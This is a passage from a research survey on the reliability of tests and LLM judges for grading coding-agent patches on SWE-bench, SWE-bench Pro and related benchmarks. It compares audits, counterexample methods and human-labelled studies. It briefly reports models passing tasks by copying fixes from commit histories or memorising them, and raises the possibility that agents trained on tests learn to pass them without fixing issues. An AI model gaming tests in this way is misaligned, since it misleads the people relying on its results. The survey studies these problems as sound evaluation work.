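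As in Guan and colleagues' study, the result depends on how partial marks are counted. Here, counting them differently reverses the result for the same patches and the same judge.

The line between near misses and judge errors is also blurry. Broken imports appear among the near misses as an incidental flaw and among the judge errors as a defect that any careful reviewer should catch. Faros AI made only one judgment per case and says the percentages could be off by a few points.

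A more basic weakness of the control is that it can't detect a checklist that is too lenient. If the NodeBB checklist mentioned only the user's current profile picture, for instance, the gold patch would get full marks, but so would a patch that leaves the older files behind. The control would show that the checklist can be used to identify correct work, but the question in all 152 cases is whether it can also be used to identify incorrect work. Answering that requires a second control that should score badly, such as an empty patch or the gold patch with a piece removed. Zhang, Bai and colleagues tested DeepSWE's graders this way.

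Faros AI also tried to use disagreements between its judge and the tests to find broken tasks, but reports that this did not work. The disagreements occurred on sound and broken tasks alike, mainly because the judge gives a graded score, which differs from the tests' pass or fail result on every near miss. Looking at several patches for the same task was more useful. When several sensible solutions with different designs all fail, the test is probably too strict.

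### A script that shows the patch misbehaving

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, looked for wrong patches that pass the tests, and required more than a model's opinion to call a patch wrong. They used SWE-Gym, a collection of tasks for training coding agents, and first removed or repaired tasks whose tests seemed to reject correct fixes. They then collected 1,854 different passing patches written by the small model Qwen3.5-9B.

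Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol each labelled every patch as correct, incorrect or uncertain. Each model received the issue, the relevant code and the patch, but not the gold patch or the tests. A model that labelled a patch incorrect also had to write a *counterexample*, a short script meant to expose the mistake. The researchers ran the script on the original code, the code with the gold patch and the code with the agent's patch.

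| Original code | Gold patch | Agent's patch | Counts as proof? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output A | Output A | Output B | Yes, because the agent changed behaviour that the maintainers left alone |
| Output A | Output B | Output A | No, although the agent may have missed part of the fix |
| Output A | Output B | Output C | No, although the agent may have fixed the issue wrongly |

For example, one patch for a task from the data library pandas passes all the tests but ignores an option called `into`. A script that uses the option reveals this.

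The method requires the original code and the gold patch to agree, so that a different output from the agent's patch means the agent changed something the maintainers kept as it was. Where the two differ, the gold patch's output may be just one of several acceptable choices, so another output need not be wrong. Because of this requirement, the method only finds regressions and can never confirm that a fix is incomplete.

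The estimated share of wrong patches depends heavily on how much evidence is required.

| Standard for calling a passing patch wrong | Patches | Share of 1,854 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol calls it incorrect | 1,088 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 calls it incorrect | 705 | 38% |
| Both call it incorrect | 656 | 35% |
| Both call it incorrect and a counterexample confirms a regression | 484 | 26% |

The two models agreed only moderately, with a kappa of 0.50. GPT-6.1 Sol rejected more than 1.5 times as many patches as Claude Opus 5.5. A study with a single adjudicator could therefore reach quite different conclusions depending on which model it used. This caution applies to Li's figure of 49.1% for rejected passes, which comes from a single model.

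Both models rejected 172 patches for which no script gave the required result. Some of these rejections may be false alarms, but others may be right, because a patch that fixes only half the problem and breaks nothing else would also end up in this group. Zhang, Xu and colleagues count these patches as undetermined, along with every other patch that is neither a confirmed false acceptance nor labelled correct by both models. Undetermined patches make up 37.3% of the total. Excluding these and the confirmed false acceptances leaves about 37%, which both models labelled correct.

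Just over half of the tasks with a passing patch (224 of 432) had at least one confirmed false acceptance. False acceptances were about as common among patches written during training. In a random sample of 300 of those patches, 87 (29%) were confirmed as false acceptances by the same standard.

A counterexample proves that the patch behaves differently, but someone still has to decide whether the difference is a mistake. Two of the researchers labelled 15 of the confirmed cases without using AI or knowing the verdicts. One considered 10 of the patches incorrect and the other 12. If those proportions held for all 484 confirmed cases, about 17% to 21% of the passing patches would be wrong by human judgment, instead of 26%, though 15 cases are too few for a precise correction.

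### Turning the counterexamples into tests

A counterexample can also become a permanent test, so that the script rejects the same mistake next time. Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept such a test only if the original code and the gold patch passed it, the wrong patch failed it, and it rejected no other passing patch that might be correct. The 493 tests they kept, covering 143 tasks, catch 264 of the 484 confirmed false acceptances.

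The last condition explains why the new tests did not catch more bad patches. One task in pydantic, a library for checking data, requires a type of email address to be readable from JSON. Of the seven distinct patches that passed, five were confirmed to be wrong, each with a counterexample. But three of the tests made from these counterexamples also rejected a patch that only one of the models judged incorrect, and a fourth rejected another patch on which the models disagreed. The researchers discarded those four tests, and the remaining one catches only one of the five bad patches.

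Stricter tests always risk being overspecified, and a new test based on a model's idea of correct behaviour can be as overspecified as one written by a maintainer. Checking the test against several independent solutions reduces the risk, but only if some of those solutions are correct. For many tasks, the researchers had no correct patch other than the gold patch, so they added no tests.

### Running failed patches again without the disputed check

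The corresponding experiment for an accepted failure is to remove the part of the test that may be unfair and run the rest. If the patch then passes, that part alone caused the failure.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues reran the tests on 515 failed patches from two training runs. The patches came from 20 tasks that the untrained model sometimes solved, but whose tests contained checks that the two models had flagged as likely to reject correct fixes. With those checks removed, 153 of the patches (30%) passed. The other 70% still failed, so even when a test is known to be suspect, most of the patches that fail it have some other problem.

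One pandas task in these runs is to add a warning when a program passes JSON text directly to a certain function. The issue does not specify the wording, but the test requires the maintainers' exact sentence. Fifteen patches failed only this test, and 11 passed once the researchers removed the check on the wording. A judge that accepted those 11 would have been right by the standard of the issue.

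Running the code does not help settle a disagreement about what the issue asks for. In MONAI, a library for medical imaging, an issue reports that a function called `ToTensor` adds an unwanted dimension to arrays with no dimensions. The test also passes the function a plain integer, so a patch that repairs only arrays fails. Claude and GPT disagreed about whether it was fair to fail such a patch. One held that the issue concerns only arrays, while the other pointed out that the issue names the underlying cause and demonstrates it with an integer.

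### How far the results agree

| Study | Who or what decides | Knows the test result? | Knows the judge's verdict? | New code run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | GPT-5.5 | No | No | No |
| Datacurve's audit | One judge | Reportedly yes | It is the judge | Not reported |
| Faros AI | One model, with the gold patch's score as a control | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, passing patches | Two models and a counterexample | Not shown the tests, but all patches had passed | No separate judge | Yes |

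When the judge accepted a patch that had failed the tests, Li and Faros AI both found that the judge was right about 23% of the time. The match is partly luck, since they used different benchmarks, judges and rules for choosing cases. But Faros AI had a commercial reason to favour its judge and showed the reviewing model the judge's reasoning, yet most of the patches in its sample were still found not to work fully.

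Datacurve's audit can't confirm or contradict that figure, because it assumes the judge is right in every disagreement. It suggests the figure would be higher on SWE-bench Pro than on a benchmark with more careful tests. But Faros AI's patches also come from SWE-bench Pro, and the judge was found wrong in most of the disagreements over them.

Judges do better when they object to a passing patch. GPT-5.5 agreed with about half of these objections. In the SWE-Gym study, 484 of the 656 patches that both models rejected (74%) had a counterexample. Two people checked a sample of 15 counterexamples, and one endorsed 10 while the other endorsed 12. Together, these proportions suggest that about half or more of the joint rejections were right. The true share could well be higher, because this estimate counts all 172 rejections without a counterexample as mistakes.

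A plausible reason for this difference is that a judge can correctly reject a passing patch by finding one input where the patch fails and that the tests never try, and others can then check that input. To correctly accept a failing patch, the judge must be right that the patch has no faults, even on the input where the test found a failure.

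## Audits of the tests themselves

The studies described so far all start from a judge's verdict on a patch. Engineers and researchers have also checked the tests without using a judge, and found many that reject correct patches and many that accept wrong ones. But most of their headline figures describe either tasks or patches chosen because they looked suspicious, so they don't measure how often the test script grades patches incorrectly overall.

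### Tests that demand unstated details

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by screening 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, partly to remove tests that reject correct patches. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), many faulty tests survived the screening.

The new audit, published in February 2026, covered 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not consistently solve in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every problem they flagged. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

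| Fault | Share of the 138 | Tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow tests, which require a particular implementation | 35.5% | 49 |
| Wide tests, which check functionality that the issue does not mention | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |

The tests for pylint-4551, a task from the code checker Pylint, can fail a correct patch. The issue asks for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints. The maintainers put part of their fix in a new function, `get_annotation`, which their test file imports. If a patch reads the type hints correctly but has no function of that name, the import fails and the tests never run. Jimenez and colleagues' filter for such tests missed this one.

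The task sympy-18199, from the mathematics library SymPy, has a wide test. The maintainers' pull request fixed three issues with one function, and its tests cover all three, but the task description contains only one. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two. A judge that accepted those patches would be right based on the issue alone.

### Why 59.4% does not describe the whole benchmark

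OpenAI picked the 138 tasks because o3 often failed them. Faulty tests cause failures, so this sample should contain far more faulty tests than a random one would. Some sources nevertheless apply the 59.4% figure to the whole benchmark. A developer guide by theorydelta, for instance, gives it as the share of problems in SWE-bench Verified that have material issues. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch correctness in automated program repair* that an estimate for the whole benchmark would need a representative sample.

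If the reviewers were right, at least 82 of the 500 tasks (16.4%) are faulty. The 362 tasks outside the audit were ones that o3 solved consistently, so few of them can have tests that reject nearly every correct patch. Some may have tests that are too lenient, which the audit was not designed to find.

Brand and Denain at Epoch AI had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the tasks in the whole benchmark were flawed, which is below OpenAI's minimum estimate. The estimates may differ partly because the two groups count different things as flaws. OpenAI describes its faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible to solve, yet GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible.

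Memorisation probably explains some of those successes. In one Django task (django-14725), the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from around Django 4.1 and expected hidden tests to check the new behaviour. Overspecified tests are therefore harder to pass for a model that works only from the issue than for one that remembers the maintainers' fix.

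### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

In July 2026, after an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 tasks, OpenAI withdrew its February recommendation that developers switch to that benchmark. An automated filter had flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, based on their instructions, tests and models' attempts. OpenAI then had these tasks reviewed in two ways.

In one review, AI agents that could access the repository and run tests investigated each task several times. A researcher then read their summaries and judged 200 tasks (27.4% of the benchmark) to be broken. In the other review, five engineers reviewed each task and identified 249 broken tasks (34.1%). The engineers' categories overlapped with the agents' in 74% of cases. Unlike the reviewers in SWE-Cycle, the engineers had to form their own view from the task, the tests and the gold patch before they consulted the pipeline's analysis.

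Both counts could be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged. The engineers' count could instead be too high, because reviewing only flagged tasks may have made them quicker to find fault. Including some unflagged tasks would have shown how often they call a sound task broken.

In some of the broken tasks, the tests contradict the instructions. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes one from the OpenLibrary project, where the instructions specify a single space and the hidden test requires two. A forum post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, describes another from flipt, a program for switching software features on and off. The maintainers had accidentally made the operator "is not one of" behave like "is one of". They later fixed this, but the benchmark uses the tests from before the fix, so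 an agent that implements the operator correctly will fail.

The tests in other broken tasks check too little and let incomplete patches pass. This was the most common label for 4.1% of the benchmark in the agents' review and 9.4% in the engineers'. The forum post suggests that the problem is more widespread. It describes an audit of 100 random tasks, done with help from Claude, that found lenient tests to be among the most common faults. For example, one NodeBB task requires that users be able to register with an invitation and no email address, but both tests supply an email address.

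OpenAI's filter may have missed many lenient tests because it relied partly on records of failed attempts, which don't include wrong patches that passed. Finding those patches requires examining the attempts that passed.

### Comparing passing patches with the gold patch

In *SWE-Bench+*, an early audit, Aleithan, Xue and colleagues (2024) read 251 passing patches that an agent running GPT-4 had written for the original SWE-bench. They compared each one with the gold patch and judged 78 (31%) incorrect, incomplete or in the wrong place. For another 82 (33%), the issue or its comments already contained the solution.

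The paper's best-known result is that removing both the patches with leaked solutions and those classified as wrong lowers the agent's resolve rate from 12.47% to 3.97%. The body of the paper also gives 5.49%, apparently because that figure keeps 35 patches whose logs did not confirm that every test had passed. A leaked solution makes the benchmark too easy, but the patch may still be correct. Removing only the 78 patches classified as wrong in the paper would leave a resolve rate of about 9%.

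Even some of those 78 may be correct. In one example, the agent had to make a Django collection reversible. Aleithan, Xue and colleagues say that the outputs differ because the gold patch reverses the underlying dictionary, whereas the agent's patch reverses only its keys. But reversing a Python dictionary yields its keys in reverse order, so if those descriptions are accurate, both patches should produce the same sequence.

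Running the code avoids this kind of mistake. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) examined 877 passing patches that three agents had written for SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's script runs only the test files that the maintainers changed in their pull request, so Wang and colleagues first ran all of the project's other test files too. After excluding unstable tests and tests that only enforce coding conventions, they found that 68 of the patches (7.8%) failed a test that the gold patch passes.

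They then looked for differences that no existing test covers, using a tool they call PatchDiff:

1. The tool records which functions the maintainers' tests call on the way to the changed code, and selects up to ten with the shortest path to it.
2. For each function, GPT-4o mini reads the agent's patch, the gold patch and the surrounding code. It writes tests that should pass with one patch and fail with the other.
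3. The tool runs each test 20 times with each patch. It keeps a test that passes all 20 times with one patch and fails at least once with the other.

PatchDiff found a difference in behaviour for 260 of the 877 patches (29.6%). Running all the maintainers' tests had missed 215 of these.

In one SymPy task (sympy-22714), creating a point with a certain option off produced an error about imaginary coordinates, even when the coordinates were real numbers. The gold patch corrects the check. The agent's patch skips it whenever the option is off, which removes the false error but also lets through points with imaginary coordinates. PatchDiff exposed this with a test that creates such a point.

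An agent's patch can behave differently from the gold patch and still be correct, so the researchers inspected a sample of 77 of the 260 patches. They found 22 incorrect and 4 correct, and could not decide about the other 51. One of the undecided patches lets users save a Matplotlib figure to a file. When the figure is loaded, its drawing surface is empty with the agent's patch but available with the gold patch, and the issue does not specify which behavior is correct.

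If the sample is representative, the estimated share of wrong patches is

$$\frac{260 \times \frac{22}{77} + 23}{877} \approx 11\%$$

where 23 is the number of patches that failed the fuller set of maintainers' tests but that PatchDiff did not flag. If all 51 undecided patches were wrong too, the share would be about 31%. The range is wide mainly because issues leave so much unsaid. (The SWE-Gym counterexamples gave 26%, but for patches by a much smaller model.)

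Half of the 22 incorrect patches failed tests that the project already had but that SWE-bench does not run, so the script could catch these patches with little extra work by running those tests too.

### Adding tests and grading again

*UTBoost* used GPT-4o to write new tests for SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified, and two researchers reviewed the cases where an agent's patch and the gold patch got different results. They concluded that 36 tasks had inadequate tests. One of these tasks was to make a curve-fitting function in the plotting library Seaborn handle missing data. The original test removes the x and y values from the same rows. One agent's patch drops the missing values from each column separately and raises an error if the columns end up with different lengths, so it passes the original test but fails a new one in which only an x value is missing.

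| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches for those tasks that fail the new tests | 170 of 599 (28.4%) | 92 of 584 (15.7%) |
| Passing patches that fail after repairs to the log parser | 64 | 79 |
| Patches newly failed in all | 176 | 169 |
| Leaderboard entries whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The percentages apply only to the tasks with inadequate tests, so they are weak evidence about passing patches in general. The changes in rank were also not always large. On SWE-bench Verified, the top two agents fell from 55.0% and 54.2% to a tie at 53.6%.

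The later *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to write tests for code that the original tests never reach. GPT-5 also wrote subtly wrong versions of the gold patch that still passed, then wrote tests to catch them. The new tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches (19.8%) from 30 leading agents on SWE-bench Verified, while UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches. The top agent's resolve rate fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it dropped to fifth place.

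*Probe to Generate* (2026) also uses altered gold patches to find gaps in tests. In django-11276, the maintainers' test checks the output of the `escape()` function but never calls `urlize()`, which processes web addresses and which the change also affects. An altered patch that does not account for `urlize()` still passes.

Wu and colleagues note that adding a test to a suite can never make a failing patch pass, but it can make a correct patch fail. Yu and colleagues checked all 500 tasks and found that 53 had new tests tied to details of the gold patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the 19.8%. Excluding the 53 tasks gives 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2%.

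Some of the remaining rejections are debatable. In django-10973, the task is to pass a database password to another program through an environment variable, which must be text. The gold patch converts the password to text first. Twenty-five patches skip this step and fail a new test that uses a number as the password, although they work with any password given as text. If the issue doesn't mention numeric passwords, the new test could count as wide by OpenAI's definition. Yu and colleagues reviewed 100 of the rejected patches, but they sorted them by type of error and had no category for correct patches.

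### What maintainers would merge

For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest review patches that five models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified issues. The main comparison covers 265 patches that passed the tests. The maintainers knew these patches had passed, but METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each one.

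The reviewing maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the passing patches, even after METR adjusted for their strictness. The review included 47 gold patches that the projects had already merged. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so METR divided the models' merge rates by 0.68. On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the resolve rate, compared with 34.9 points before the adjustment.

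The maintainers chose among three main reasons for a rejection: poor code quality, breaking other code, or a failure of the core functionality. Only the last two suggest that the tests accepted a patch that does not work, so the share of passing patches that fail to resolve the issue may be less than half. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the gold patches, even though the projects had already merged those fixes.

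An earlier and much smaller study, METR's *Research Update* (2025), shows that a patch can resolve an issue without being ready to merge. METR's researchers reviewed 15 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet for two other projects and considered none ready to merge, though four had passed the maintainers' tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own and three had formatting problems, but only one had a fault in its core functionality. A judge that rejected all four would be right if it were grading readiness to merge, but wrong about three of them if it were grading whether they resolved the issue.

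METR also checked whether the tests reject valid patches. In its 2026 study, maintainers reviewed 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found valid patches for only one issue. This is far below OpenAI's 59.4%, possibly because OpenAI selected tasks that a strong model kept failing, while METR chose its 31 patches neither at random nor by difficulty. With only 27 issues, the true share of issues with valid patches could also be as high as 19%. METR counted a patch as valid if a maintainer would merge it, and since the maintainers turned down many gold patches, they may also have turned down failing patches that do resolve the issue.

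### Flawed tasks and wrong verdicts

OpenAI's figures count tasks, while Wang and colleagues count patches. The two kinds of figure can differ greatly, because a flawed test does not misjudge every patch. An overspecified test rejects a correct patch only when the patch lacks the unstated detail the test requires, and a lenient test accepts a wrong patch only when it misses the error.

Even researchers who study test quality sometimes confuse the share of tasks that have overly strict tests with the share of correct patches that tests reject. Yu and colleagues report a "false-negative rate" of 10.6% for their new tests, but they calculated it by dividing the 53 tasks with overly strict tests by the total of 500 tasks. The share of correct patches those tests rejected could be much lower or higher.

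Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks. Twenty have overspecified tests that two thirds of correct patches fail, and another 20 have lenient tests that half of wrong patches pass. The tests for the other 60 grade every patch correctly. A weak agent writes correct patches for 30% of the tasks in each group, and a strong agent does so for 90%.

| | Weak agent | Strong agent |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches | 30 | 90 |
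| Correct patches that fail (false rejections) | 4 | 12 |
| Wrong patches that pass (false acceptances) | 7 | 1 |
| Measured resolve rate | 33% | 79% |
| Share of passes that are wrong verdicts | 7 of 33 (21%) | 1 of 79 (1%) |
| Share of failures that are wrong verdicts | 4 of 67 (6%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |

For both agents, 40% of the tasks are flawed, but only 11% to 13% of the verdicts are wrong. The tests slightly overrate the weak agent and considerably underrate the strong one. Pass verdicts are more reliable for the strong agent than for the weak one, but fail verdicts are much less reliable. The tests wrongly reject 13% of each agent's correct patches, but the strong agent writes more correct patches and fewer incorrect ones, so wrong rejections make up a larger share of its failures.

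### Which error grows as agents improve

The example suggests that false rejections become the bigger problem as agents improve, and OpenAI's audit allows a rough estimate of its current size. The best resolve rate on SWE-bench Verified at the time was 80.9%, which leaves about 95 failures. If the 82 faulty tasks included the 31 nearly impossible ones that GPT-5.2 solved, 51 faulty tasks remained. If a model with that resolve rate failed all 51, they would make up more than half of its failures.

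Fewer than half of its failures would necessarily be wrong verdicts, though, because a patch can be wrong even when the test is unfair. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues removed suspect checks from tests in SWE-Gym, only 30% of the failed patches passed. At that rate, about 15 of the 95 failures, or one in six, would be false rejections. The share is probably higher for a leading model, because the SWE-Gym patches came from a small model that made more real mistakes.

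False rejections would grow faster if models didn't find ways around overspecified tests. The best pass rate on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. At that rate, the top model passed about 587 of the 731 tasks and failed about 144, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 tasks that the engineers called broken. Lenient tests account for some of these passes. But even if the model passed all 69 tasks that the engineers faulted mainly for low coverage, it must have passed at least 36 of the other 180.

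The model may have guessed the missing details from the surrounding code or memorized the maintainers' fix in training. Some models also found the fix while working. The Decoder reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-bench Pro in June 2026 because models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Patches that pass in any of these ways may well be correct, so the verdicts on them can be right even though the tasks are flawed.

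It is less clear that false acceptances are declining. In Yu and colleagues' study of 30 agents, the new tests rejected 21% of the top agent's patches that had passed the original tests, compared with an average of 20%. But all 30 agents ranked near the top of the leaderboard, so we can learn little from this comparison about how they differ from much weaker ones. Agents trained to pass tests might also improve at passing them faster than they improve at fixing the issue, in which case false acceptances would not fall as they do in the example.

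Given the growth in false rejections, judges that accept a failing patch should be right more often when it comes from a strong agent than from a weak one. Li's comparison of strong and weak agents did not show this, but the sample for each agent may be too small to reveal a trend, and even the strongest agent had many genuine failures.

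## Judges checked against human labels

Because tests pass some incorrect patches and fail some correct ones, some researchers instead compare a judge's verdicts with those of people who reviewed the same patches. In such studies at Google and Meta, the judges erred mostly by accepting patches that people rejected. Research on short programs found the opposite, that models rejected correct code, but many of the programs labelled correct turned out to have bugs.

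### Rubrics corrected by people

*Towards a Human-in-the-Loop Framework*, by researchers at Google, has the most detailed comparison. It uses bugs found by sanitizers, which are tools that check a running program for errors such as reading uninitialized memory.

The researchers first measured how well people agree with each other. Three of them reviewed 52 patches for five bugs, each writing a rubric from the bug report and the gold patch. Their agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.31. When the same person graded the patches again using a colleague's rubric, the kappa between the two sets of verdicts was only 0.35 to 0.49. Two people using the same rubric reached 0.53 to 0.84. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what to require of a patch.

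For the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted a rubric for each of 50 bugs. One developer edited each draft and another checked the edits. They changed 44 drafts, usually by deleting something. They removed unnecessary requirements from 31 drafts, and from 10 they removed requirements that only the gold patch would meet. Those requirements would have made the rubric overspecified, as a test can be. The edits were mostly small, with a median of 14% of the draft's length.

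Three researchers then used the corrected rubrics to label 115 patches for 48 of the bugs as valid or invalid. They worked independently and without seeing the judge's verdicts, unlike the reviewers in Guan and colleagues' study. All three agreed on 81 patches (70.4%). Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa corrects for chance agreement, was 0.60. They then discussed the other 34, and the final labels were 44 valid and 71 invalid.

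All 115 patches passed the test that had exposed the bug, but the raters considered 62% of them invalid. They applied a demanding standard, closer to whether a patch is fit to merge than whether it resolves the issue. In the published example, a program reads an uninitialized variable, and the rubric requires the patch to set the variable to the right value where it is declared. A patch that set it in the class's constructor instead could fix the bug and still be rated invalid.

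Gemini 2.5 Pro was also the judge. The table shows its errors, measured against the raters' consensus. The counts in the last three rows are calculated from the published precision and recall.

| What the judge had besides the bug report and patch | Kappa | Invalid patches accepted | Valid patches rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected rubric | 0.57 | 22 of 71 (31%) | 3 of 44 (7%) |
| Uncorrected rubric | 0.38 | 19 of 71 (27%) | 15 of 44 (34%) |
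| Gold patch, no rubric | 0.39 | 29 of 71 (41%) | 7 of 44 (16%) |
| Uncorrected rubric written without a template | 0.29 | 35 of 71 (49%) | 8 of 44 (18%) |

With the corrected rubrics, the judge accepted 93% of the valid patches (its recall), but only 65% of the patches it accepted were valid (its precision). With the uncorrected rubrics, recall was 66% and precision 60%. Precision rose only because the judge accepted 12 more valid patches, while also accepting three more invalid ones. The Google researchers take the rise as a sign that the corrections also stopped the judge from accepting bad patches, but these counts don't support that.

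The kappa of 0.75 emphasised in the abstract applies only to the 81 patches on which all the raters agreed. Precision on those patches was 80% and recall was 94%.

These figures measure how well the judge applies a rubric that the raters also used. If a rubric was wrong, the judge and the raters could agree and both be wrong. The patches also came from a single agent, and nearly all the bugs were in C++ code.

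### What the raters and the judge disputed

Only 2 of the 34 disputes among the raters were about whether the code worked. In 15 cases a rater had overlooked a requirement, and in 8 the rubric was unclear. The other 9 were about changes that went beyond the fix.

The judge's 25 errors had similar causes: 10 overlooked requirements, 9 disagreements about unnecessary changes and 6 unclear rubrics. The developers' corrections may have contributed to the disagreements about unnecessary changes, since they removed a demand for minimal changes from the drafts. The researchers now propose a general rule that any unnecessary change invalidates a patch. This would probably improve agreement, but it would also fail patches that fix the bug and tidy up nearby code.

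The researchers also ran the judge on all 504 patches that had passed the tests, and it rejected 219 of them (43.5%). In 60.6% of the rejections, the judge said the patch broke a specific rubric requirement, often one about style or design. In another 26.6%, it said the patch did not address the root cause. In five cases the judge was plainly wrong, citing compilation errors in patches that had compiled and passed the tests.

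### Matching the maintainers' fix

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) reports better agreement on a narrower question. In its benchmark, agents try to repair crashes in the Linux kernel, and Gemini 3 Flash judges whether each patch is equivalent to the maintainers' fix, by majority of nine votes.

To check the judge, Huang and colleagues obtained comparisons that an earlier team had made by hand for 79 bugs. The judge agreed with them on 71, an accuracy of about 90%, and its F1 score was 83%. It accepted 3 of the 54 patches that people considered different from the maintainers' fix and rejected 5 of the 25 that they considered equivalent. Kappa works out to about 0.76. These figures may be slightly optimistic, because Huang and colleagues chose Gemini 3 Flash after it did best of four models on these bugs. The others scored 86% to 87%.

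The judge is told to count two patches as equivalent only if they have the same structure and logic, apart from variable names. It should therefore reject a correct patch that takes a different approach, so the 90% does not show how well it recognises correct patches. Huang and colleagues treat the share of equivalent patches as a lower bound on the share of valid ones. With Claude Opus 4.5, an agent stopped 74% of the crashes, but only about 20% of its patches were equivalent to the maintainers' fix, so the share that were valid lies between those two figures.

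### Predicting what engineers will accept

*Agentic Program Repair from Test Failures at Scale* (Maddila, Tait and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Meta in which an agent repairs code after a test fails and a judge screens its patches before an engineer sees them. The judge is a fairly small Llama model whose prompt includes ten examples of acceptable patches and ten of unacceptable ones. A patch can be unacceptable even if it works, for example because it uses an outdated library.

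Engineers labelled 244 of the agent's patches and found 57 acceptable and 187 unacceptable.

| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Engineers accept** | 46 | 11 |
| **Engineers reject** | 115 | 72 |

The judge let through 61% of the unacceptable patches. Its overall accuracy was 48%, whereas rejecting every patch would have scored 77%. But Maddila and colleagues wanted a filter whose rejections were reliable, and 87% of them were correct. (One of their tables gives the precision figures for the wrong classes, but the counts in the text make clear which is which.)

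Even as a filter, the judge helped only a little, raising the share of acceptable patches from 23% to 29%. In three months of real use, engineers merged 25.5% of the patches they received. This figure is only roughly comparable, because engineers never reviewed a fifth of those patches, and some of the tests had already been fixed by the time the patch arrived.

### Judges that reject correct code

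*Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that models often call correct code faulty. The study used 737 pairs of short Python programs from the HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs benchmarks. Each pair consists of a program labelled correct and a version labelled buggy, and comes with a written requirement. The labels come from the benchmarks, so no one reviewed the programs for the study.

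Five models judged whether programs met the requirement, reading one program at a time without running it. One prompt required only a yes or no. Another also required an explanation, and the fullest required an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no.

Most of the models became stricter when the prompt asked for more than a yes-or-no answer. GPT-4o rejected 26.2% of the correct HumanEval programs with the yes-or-no prompt, 58.5% when it had to explain its answer, and 73.2% when it also had to supply a fix. Its false acceptance rate fell from 2.4% to zero. Mistral Small, however, became more lenient on HumanEval when it had to explain its answers. Its false rejection rate fell from 35.9% to 31.1%, and its false acceptance rate rose from 6.7% to 14.6%.

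Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 wrongful rejections by their stated reason. In nearly half (48.2%), the stated reason was an error in the program's logic, often without an input that would show it. In another 14.1%, it was failure to meet a requirement that was not in the task.

Their remedy is to run the model's proposed fix alongside the original program, using the benchmark's tests and extra inputs generated by GPT-4o:

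1. If both programs pass and give the same outputs, the fix was unnecessary and the rejection becomes an acceptance.
2. If the original passes and the fix fails, the rejection also becomes an acceptance.
3. If the original fails and the fix passes, the rejection stands.
4. If both fail, the model judges the program again, up to twice.

Averaged over the five models, the method cut false rejections from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP, while false acceptances rose slightly in most cases. But it needs tests, and anyone with good tests could grade the program with them directly. The more useful part of the method is comparing outputs, which doesn't require knowing the right answer.

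### Correcting the labels

Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, repeated the experiment with six newer models and found serious problems in the data. The original code defined the tests for MBPP, the largest of the three benchmarks, but never ran them. MBPP's 533 pairs also cover only 91 requirements, so a single wrong label could count against a model several times. More than half of its distinct buggy programs did not compile, mostly because of bad indentation, which the prompt told the models to ignore. Apart from indentation, 28 of these "buggy" programs were identical to a correct one.

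Farrag first checked the labels against stronger tests, then examined each disputed program. For each set of labels, the table gives the share of correct programs that the models rejected.

| Models and labels | Yes or no only | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Farrag's models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Farrag's models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
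| Farrag's models, disputed programs also investigated | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The last two rows also include Java programs, so they are not exactly comparable with the others. Still, most of the drop occurs between the first two rows, which have the same programs and scoring, so the newer models are probably the main reason. Wrong labels accounted for much of what remained. Among the programs that a model had rejected under the fullest prompt, one round of checks found 39 more that were defective, and a model had named the defect in 29 of them.

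The investigation concentrated on programs that a model had rejected, so it may not have found defects that every model missed. The newer models' false acceptance rate of about 1% may therefore be an underestimate.

Farrag also retested Jin and Chen's remedy. On the Python programs with labels checked by stronger tests, it reduced false rejections from 12.5% to 8.6%. Many of the remaining rejections were justified. In 82 of them, the fix and the supposedly correct program gave different outputs on some input, and in 57 of those the requirement supported the fix.

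### Why judges err in different directions

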